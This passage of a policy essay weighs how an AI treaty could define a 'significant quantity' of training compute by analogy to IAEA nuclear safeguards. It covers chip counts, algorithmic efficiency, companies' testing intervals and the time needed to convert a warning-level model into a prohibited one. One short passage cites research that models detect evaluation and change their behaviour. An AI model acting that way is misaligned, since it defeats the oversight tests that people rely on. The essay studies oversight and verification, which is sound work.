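An outside analyst calculating Iran's breakout time in late 2026 would not know how much of the uranium was still usable, how many working centrifuges Iran had or whether it had anywhere to run them. If the stock enriched to 60 per cent survived and Iran could reach it, only about 3 per cent of the enrichment work would remain, and even a small plant could finish it quickly. If the uranium was out of reach and no plant was working, the breakout time could be years. The 440.9-kilogram figure that news reports still quoted in November 2026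 is an estimate for 13 June 2025.

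## What could count as a significant quantity in AI

Analysts who disagree about Iran's breakout time still agree on counting kilograms of uranium-235 and working centrifuges. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to choose what to count. Following the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity (SQ), they would then set the amount at which they could no longer rule out the possibility of someone building a prohibited model.

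Plutonium suits this kind of accounting because it is scarce, inspectors can weigh it, and nobody can copy it. None of the four main candidates for a significant quantity in AI has all three properties.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Countable? | Hard to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, because chips are | Yes, with access to records or machines | The work is, but the resulting model is not |
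| Chips multiplied by time | Yes | Yes, if inspectors know where the chips are | Yes |
| Computation for running a model | Less so, since running takes far less than training | In total, but not by purpose | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Not once copies circulate | No |

### Training compute and chips

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the operations leave no material for an inspector to weigh, and outsiders' estimates for finished models are often unreliable.

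Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to track. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest input to AI to govern. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A government can deny someone chips far more easily than data or algorithms, and a few companies dominate the key steps of chip production. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the most advanced chips produced in 2022.

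A number of chips is not yet a quantity of training, however. If *N* chips can each perform *s* operations per second and run for a time *t* at a fraction *u* of their full speed, they perform

*F* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

operations. Even a small cluster will reach any total eventually, so a limit on chips only makes sense with an assumption about how long a violator would be willing to wait. Chips also differ in speed. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia that can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. Converting chips into H100-equivalents is like converting uranium of different enrichments into kilograms of uranium-235.

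A state that builds a weapon from 8 kilograms of plutonium no longer has that plutonium available for another, but a developer that finishes a training run can start another on the same chips. An inventory of chips therefore indicates how many significant quantities of training a developer could do per year, much as an inventory of centrifuges indicates the capacity of an enrichment plant.

### The enrichment analogy

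Sastry and colleagues compare nuclear technology and AI step by step. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. In this comparison, chips correspond to uranium and training corresponds to enrichment. Both processes are slow and expensive, both can lead to safe or harmful products, and outsiders could monitor both.

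The paper points out that the comparison of chips to nuclear material is inexact, because the chips do not become the model. They process data, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

This second version seems more useful for safeguards. Training compute then corresponds to separative work rather than kilograms of uranium. An inspector can verify a stock of uranium by finding and measuring it, but verifying an amount of work requires knowing how many machines ran, for how long and what they were doing. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges years before it lost track of the uranium.

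Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. A capable model also has more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's purpose is harder to infer. But the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear supply industry. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, some steps in chip production depend on a single company.

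The analogy is most seriously limited when applied to model weights. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing them. Nuclear weapon designs are also easy to copy, but having a design has often not been enough to produce a weapon. Published weights let a person with moderate expertise run a model without training it, which takes much less computing power. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a stock of enriched uranium that anyone could duplicate at almost no cost.

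### Weights and the computation for running them

One copy of a prohibited model is enough to break the agreement, so counting copies would not help much. For a permitted model, the more useful figure is how much further training it would need to reach the prohibited level. A state that starts with uranium enriched to 4 per cent has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a weapon. Similarly, a developer with the weights of a warning-level model may need only a small part of the computation that a developer starting from nothing would need.

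A lawful model might also reach the prohibited level without further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a trained model's results by using more computation on each task. An agreement that counted only training compute would miss gains from these methods.

Inspectors could count the computation used to run models in the same units as the computation used to train them, but the total would be hard to interpret. A data centre that answers millions of routine questions may perform as many operations as one that spends a week on a single cyberattack. To set a significant quantity for running a model, the parties would need to know which model was running and how much computation went into one task. That would require closer monitoring of users than counting chips does.

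### Thresholds in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that sets numerical limits.

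| What the parties count | Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | 10^24 | A ban |
| Operations in further training of an existing model | 10^23 | A ban |
| Operations in a training run | 10^22 | Advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Connected chips | 16 H100-equivalents, by speed or memory | A duty to keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that ability. The parties would instead presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. The phrase "purposes unknown" in the IAEA's template has a similar effect.

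Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing the finished model may come too late. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, either. They chose a limit of 10^24 because they expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because they wanted a buffer in case methods improved. The limit is slightly below the training compute of some models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and a hundredth of what the largest runs have probably used.

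In a separate post about the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that even this limit would be a gamble. One reader replied that existing laws set much higher thresholds, at 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. The reader suspected that legislators had based those figures on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI agreed.

The lower limit on further training deals with weights that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues assume that the weights of many would be public. They consider it infeasible to stop people from running these models, but feasible to stop them from making large changes. This lower limit is the closest the draft comes to the IAEA's practice of setting different SQs for different starting materials.

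The monitoring limit of 10^22 operations is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. The chip limit of 16 H100s reflects both what would be dangerous and what inspectors could hope to find. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, and few individuals own that many because they cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, so a limit of 16 may be hard to enforce.

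The parties could exempt some activities, such as training models for self-driving cars or medicine, much as the IAEA exempts plutonium used as a heat source.

The definitions would need more work before inspectors could use them. They leave open whether several rounds of further training on one model count together. If each round counts separately, a developer could stay under the limit by training in small steps, much as a state could divert plutonium in small amounts over a year. The draft also defines training as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer who used one model to write training data for another might not have to count the computation used to write it.

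Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and SAGSI likewise called its figures provisional. But the experts who set the nuclear thresholds could consult governments that had built weapons, and there is no comparable experience for superintelligence because nobody has built one.

### How fast the quantity shrinks

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If a capability needs *Q* operations today and that number falls by a factor of *g* every year, it will need *Q*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if *g* is 3, and about 2.8 × 10^24 if *g* is 6.

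Many estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. Scher and colleagues use this figure, taken from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between about three and four times a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year using a method that also covers post-training, although one of its main inputs comes from only two families of models.

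A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope *k* measures how much capability extra computation buys. Finally, they estimated how much capability the best models gain each year beyond what their extra computation explains. If this yearly gain is Δ*b*, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

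*g* = e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

With Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, *g* is about 6. Because *k* appears in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on *g*. Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families imply a yearly gain of four or five times, and the third implies twenty. Their full range runs from 1, which means no improvement, to 50.

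MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates how fast the minimum training compute needed to match a given level of capability falls after one model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline across capability levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Overall, the author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Matching an existing model may be easier than building the first one, because later developers know that it is possible and can train on data that the first model generates.

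In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader called the method unreliable because it gave a yearly rate of about 2 at one capability level and about 30,000 at another. The reader also argued that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and that some newer models need less training only because they use more computation when they run. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60. But the reader also thought that three was too low for catch-up progress, and their forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13 times in a year.

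The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and shows when it would fit under the draft treaty's limit.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

The right rate for an agreement depends on whether anyone has already built a prohibited model. If nobody has, the catch-up rate is probably too high, because the violator has no such model to learn from. Once one exists, even in secret, the catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon others could follow.

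Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on scale, so developers of the largest models have gained far more than developers of small ones. If that is right, a cap on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. But the dependence on scale would also make inspections harder, because an important new method might show little benefit in the small training runs that the agreement still allowed.

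*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the gain might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the parties would have to monitor data as well, and the draft treaty's definition of AI methods includes how developers select and generate data.

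Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster size inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate as the computation needed. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two within two years, and eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. This is the main reason they also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, according to the 2024 study.

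Nuclear weapon designers also learned to use less material. But when Cochran and Paine called for a significant quantity one-eighth as large, they relied on techniques more than forty years old. If efficiency in AI triples every year, a threshold would have to fall to one-eighth of its original value in less than two years.

### Whether anyone can measure capability

A deeper objection is that capability, unlike the share of uranium-235 in a sample, has no agreed physical measure. Competent laboratories should find the same enrichment in the same sample, but two groups testing the same model can get different scores because they use different instructions, supporting software or amounts of computation per task.

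Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that the meaning of a particular score on their scale is unclear. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. An average like this is of limited use to an agreement that forbids a specific capability, such as carrying out large cyberattacks.

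Models may also behave differently during a test. An operator can tamper with a uranium sample, but the uranium does not change because an inspector is present. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem.

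One reply is that inspectors can count inputs and test outputs. The IAEA also counts material rather than measuring a state's ability to build a bomb. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would approve a training run based on its planned computation and methods. They could then ask for copies of the model during training, and the coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

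This reply is convincing about counting, but the link between computation and capability keeps changing, unlike the physics that connects 8 kilograms of plutonium to a nuclear device. An AI agreement would therefore need tests to keep the threshold up to date as well as to check individual models. If the tests missed dangerous capabilities, the threshold would stay too high for everyone.

The parties could reduce this risk by giving a model's successes on dangerous tasks more weight than its failures. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers elicited its abilities poorly. A single well-documented success could then be enough to lower the threshold, while raising it would take much more evidence than a series of failures.

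### A threshold with a date

An AI significant quantity could be an amount of training compute that applies to known methods and expires on a fixed date. For example, it might be 10^24 operations for a model trained from scratch with methods known on 1 January 2027, valid until 31 December 2027. A second, lower amount would apply to further training of existing models, with all rounds of training on the same weights added together.

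The expiry date affects how low the threshold has to be. If experts think that a prohibited model needs *Q* operations today and the next review is *T* years away, the threshold should be no higher than *Q*/*g*^*T*, or it could become too loose before the review. For *Q* = 10^26 and a yearly review, this gives 1.7 × 10^25 at a sixfold gain and 5 × 10^24 at a twentyfold gain. Reviewing every six months would allow a threshold of 2.2 × 10^25 even at the twentyfold rate. Uncertainty about *Q*, which may be the larger problem, calls for a further margin.

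Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. The draft treaty also lets the head of its technical body change them at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either government could restore the older, looser limit by withholding approval.

It would be safer to lower the threshold automatically at each review date unless the parties agreed that the evidence justified keeping it. Under such a rule, the SQ would have fallen after the nuclear-weapon states failed to reply when Blix asked them in 1990 about revising the IAEA's definitions.

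## Testing intervals and safety buffers in AI companies' frameworks

AI companies have already had to choose for themselves how often to test their models against a threshold, which a yearly review of the threshold does not settle. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea of company policies on severe risks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published them. Under the leading policies, the developer names capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and tests its models for signs that they are close to reaching them.

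AI developers have to test often enough that a model cannot go from safely below a threshold to above it between tests. The IAEA's timeliness goals follow similar reasoning, but they depend on the form of the nuclear material, while AI developers have based their testing intervals on effective compute and months of post-training. Crossing a developer's threshold also has milder consequences than crossing a treaty's red line, since the model then needs better protection but is not forbidden.

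### Anthropic's rule of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that had just triggered a warning would have only about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a real concern. The buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue during testing. Anthropic wanted this margin because developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious tests take time and may require fine-tuning the model first. Anthropic would pause training if a test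 gave a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready.

How long such an interval lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a developer tests after every *m*-fold rise and effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, the interval in months is

*T* = 12 × ln *m* / ln *G*.

| Rise in effective compute | Tenfold growth a year | Thirtyfold | Eighty-one-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months |
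| 4 times | 7.2 months | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 4.9 months |

The last column comes from an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year, and the time it takes to grow fourfold would fall from 7.6 months to 3.8. Tests tied to effective compute would therefore become more frequent, unlike tests scheduled by the calendar. Anthropic treats such a doubling in the rate of progress as a separate threshold if it plausibly results from AI automating AI research.

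The time a model takes to cross the buffer corresponds to conversion time. At tenfold growth, a model crosses a sixfold buffer in 9.3 months. In the worst case, it narrowly avoids a warning at one test and is not tested again for 7.2 months, which leaves 2.1 months to complete the next test and respond. At thirtyfold growth, only 1.4 months remain. Anthropic later expected testing and the decision that followed to take about a month, which would have left it less than two weeks to act. The three-monthly tests would have given an earlier warning if they were equally thorough.

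On paper, this was stricter than the IAEA's schedule. At any steady growth rate, the fourfold testing interval lasts about 77 per cent of the time needed to cross a sixfold buffer, while the IAEA's detection goals are at least as long as the conversion time.

An annual growth rate, however, averages over many models. Within a single training run, computation accumulates at a roughly steady rate, so the last fourfold increase takes three-quarters of the run, or three months of a four-month run. Tests between runs would miss this increase, so the mid-training tests were an important part of the rule.

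### How Anthropic loosened the rule

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. According to the policy's change log, the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and it said the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be.

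The next versions kept the fourfold interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. The fourfold rise would come first only if effective compute grew more than sixteenfold a year. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and argued that it should have committed to an assessment at least every six months.

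Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in post-training. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment. The rule is cautious and does not require anyone to know the exact size of the buffer, but its strictness depends on how much evidence the company demands of itself.

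Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer includes the fourfold interval or the six-month deadline for retesting. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

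Anthropic's 30 days to report a danger start when it makes its determination, so they don't limit how long it can take to discover the danger after the model gains the capability. A regular report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A change just after that date could therefore go unreported for about seven months, until the next report, unless it required a separate analysis.

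Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Testing more often would not have solved this, because confirming a result took longer than developing the next model. Anthropic says that it introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

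### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind adopted similar figures in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These tests, which it called early warning evaluations, were designed to flag a model that might reach a "critical capability level" before the next round of tests.

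In a footnote, Google DeepMind said a model should trigger the warning before it was within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. The smallest acceptable buffer was therefore the same size as the testing interval. A model that fell just short of the warning in one round could reach the critical level as the next round began, leaving no time to analyse the results or respond. An earlier warning would leave some time, but the footnote did not require one. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the testing interval was an aim, not a commitment.

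Google DeepMind (2025) still described early warning evaluations as a core part of its approach. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels trigger an assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, but before it becomes critical. Because DeepMind defines them by what a model can do, they are closer to the warning level in an AI agreement than a multiple of effective compute is. The sixfold and three-month figures come from the 2024 version, which alone does not show that they still apply.

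OpenAI set the shortest interval of the three. In 2023 it promised to test its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would mean a test every 3.6 months. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this interval as better than Anthropic's fourfold one.

The doubling rule comes from the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it should not be read as a current commitment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that models now improve without major new training runs, and gives this as a reason for automated tests that can run more often. The second version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability and requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls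 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

### Jumps between tests

All these intervals depend on the assumption that a given rise in effective compute, or a few months of post-training, can add only a limited amount of capability. In 2024 Anthropic defended its rough buffer estimates by saying that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

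Smooth progress can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, a model has the same independent chance of success at each, and one failure ruins the attempt. If the chance per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Testers would get little warning of that rise unless they scored the individual steps as well as completed attacks.

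An easier task can also serve as an early warning. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It treated this ability as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research, and planned to start testing for the full threshold once a model reached the checkpoint.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the tests come early enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had this warning before release, as early tests are meant to ensure, but it might have come too late under an agreement that banned such models.

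OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company observed failures that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The case shows a limit of any testing schedule, because running the same tests every week would not have revealed a problem they did not cover. It does not show that a capability jumped across a threshold, since these were failures of behaviour.

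### Under-elicitation

If testers elicit a model's abilities poorly, the model appears further below a threshold than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could place a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. The company counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training could make it so.

A year later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in steps before answering, and best-of-N sampling, in which testers generate several answers and keep the best. Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this, saying that the under-elicitation had been significant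 but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed them over.

That was a reasonable defence in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

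The original fourfold interval and sixfold buffer left little room for such errors. Suppose that poor elicitation hides an improvement equivalent to multiplying effective compute by *u*. A model that narrowly avoids a warning is then a factor of 6/*u* below the threshold, rather than 6. By the next test, after another fourfold rise in effective compute, it will have crossed the threshold if *u* is more than 1.5. If *u* is 2, it will be a third above the threshold.

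More frequent tests help only if they also elicit more of the model's capabilities. Someone who measures a container of plutonium can estimate the random error by measuring it again, but a tester who repeats the same poor prompts will probably underestimate the model again. Anthropic's reason for moving from testing every three months to every six therefore had some merit. Two thorough tests a year may be safer than four rushed ones, provided that the model cannot cross the buffer between tests.

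To reduce the error, Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on models without safety training, because a model that refuses to help may still have the underlying ability. Testers also had to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. These requirements should reduce *u*, but its value is still unknown, so nobody can calculate how much buffer remains.

### Who checks the margin

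A developer that sets its own safety margin also bears the consequences when a test gives a warning. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one justification for the 2026 rewrite was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's new risk reports improve transparency, especially because they cover some models in internal use. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Williams and Freund write that the company will be "grading its own homework" until it has regular independent review.

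Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are sound.

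Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and that it is running pilots. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

In 2024 Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, found the delay in its own review and published it, which is evidence of candour. But the company then doubled its own testing interval. The IAEA also relaxed its shortest deadline, but the states it inspected could not have made that change on their own.

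## Estimating the time from a warning-level model to a prohibited one

Dividing a sixfold buffer in effective compute by an average growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many days an inspector has. But the average describes developers working at their own pace, and one in a hurry could take less time. An agreement therefore needs to be based on an estimate of the AI conversion time, which is the minimum time a capable and fully prepared developer would need to get from a warning-level model to a prohibited one.

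### The shortest of several routes

A developer may have several ways to cross the buffer zone. It could remove restrictions on an ability the model already has, let the model use more computation on each task, give it better tools, train it further, or train a new model. If these routes take times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the conversion time is the shortest of them:

*C* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

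Each *t* is the total time for the steps that must happen in sequence, and a combination of methods counts as a separate route. *C* is the shortest *t* rather than the average, because the violator chooses the route. Discovering another route can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it. If inspectors know of two routes that take four and six months, *C* is at most four months. Discovering a third that takes two weeks would lower that limit to two weeks, however carefully they had measured the other two.

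Three of the IAEA's assumptions also apply to this estimate. The first is that the computing cluster already exists. The second is that the developer has tested its training method, perhaps on a smaller model or a harmless skill. The third is that the training data and evaluations are ready, so the developer can start at once and will know when it has succeeded. The estimate excludes the time needed to obtain the weights and to use the finished model.

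An AI estimate also has to state the size of the cluster, although the IAEA's estimates don't state the size of the enrichment plant. Plausible clusters differ so much in size that a range covering all of them would be too wide to be useful.

### How long a training run takes

The earlier formula for the number of operations that a cluster performs can be rearranged to give the time:

*t* = *F*/(*N* × *s* × *u*),

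where *F* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *s* their speed and *u* their utilisation, the fraction of that speed they reach. Take a run of 10^26 operations on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, at 40 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 16,000 chips performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 181 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 29.

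| Chips | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 16,000 | 181 days | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips is therefore no threat if the violator has to train a model from scratch, but it could give an existing model another 10^24 operations of training in under ten months. An agreement would need at least two estimates of *C*, one for the largest declared cluster and one for the largest cluster that inspectors might miss.

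For a given *F*, the formula underestimates how long a run takes, because it assumes that every chip works throughout and that adding chips does not lower utilisation. It also leaves out any post-training and testing after the main run. However, *F* keeps falling as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, which is at the low end of recent estimates, the 181-day run would take about 60 days a year later on the same chips. Better use of the chips could shorten the run much less, since raising utilisation from 40 to 100 per cent would cut the time by a factor of only 2.5.

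### Improving a model that already exists

A violator that already has a capable model may not need a new training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, prompting methods, and scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a long task. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result. Most of the methods gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

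For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, 1 per cent is 10^24 operations, which 16,000 chips can perform in less than two days. The same cluster would need about two and a half years to achieve a fivefold gain by training alone.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of post-training, because it counts the resources needed to apply a method but not the work of inventing it. Leaving out that work is right for a conversion time, which assumes that the developer has already tested its method. But Davidson and colleagues did not run their own experiments, and the gains they report are on particular benchmarks. A fivefold gain on a test of web browsing does not imply a fivefold gain in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Gains from different methods may also overlap, so a developer that has already used the best methods may have little left to gain from the others.

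The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still reported the fivefold gain at under 1 per cent of the cost, based on a review of 16 methods, and suggested that policymakers might need to anticipate such improvements. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the methods studied were from 2022 and 2023, so the historical record is short. Many came from the period when developers first turned raw language models into assistants, which was a one-time change.

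A later innovation, training models to work through a problem at length before answering, brought at least as large a gain. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of these reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated that the older GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pre-training compute to match early reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics.

Post-training probably also takes more compute than it did. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. When post-training is a main source of progress, a developer has good reason to devote far more than 1 per cent of its compute to it. If a violator needed 10 per cent of 10^26 operations, the same 16,000 chips would take 18 days instead of two. The 2023 figure is therefore a better guide to how little compute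 some improvements can take than to how much the next large one will need.

Scaffolding needs no training. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai and Block (2026) studied harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and keep track of the results between calls. They trained a second model on records of a harness at work to see whether it could learn to work without the harness. Even with small models and simple harnesses, the original model with its harness did significantly better than the trained model without one. They also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science, that a harness can perform some computations that a single pass through a model of fixed depth cannot. An inspector who tests a model without its harness could therefore underestimate what the whole system can do.

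*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gives a reason to expect smaller gains from specialised harnesses in future. Developers increasingly train their best models inside a coding agent, rewarding them for planning, running and correcting their work over many steps. The paper suggests that a strong model with a basic harness tends to catch up with a weaker model that has a specialised one. This is compatible with Gai and Block's result, because the strong model still has a harness. If the paper is right, a specialised harness adds most to older or weaker models, which an agreement would be most likely to leave in circulation.

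A stronger model can also build the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, which then did much better on 3,900 test items about what people believe and know. Between them, the best harnesses corrected 97 per cent of the items the model had originally got wrong. But the strongest harnesses worked partly by turning regularities in the tests into fixed procedures, so much of the gain might disappear on a messier task. Even so, a violator of an agreement could have a lawful model improve another one in an afternoon, with no training run for inspectors to notice.

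### What developers have done in the open

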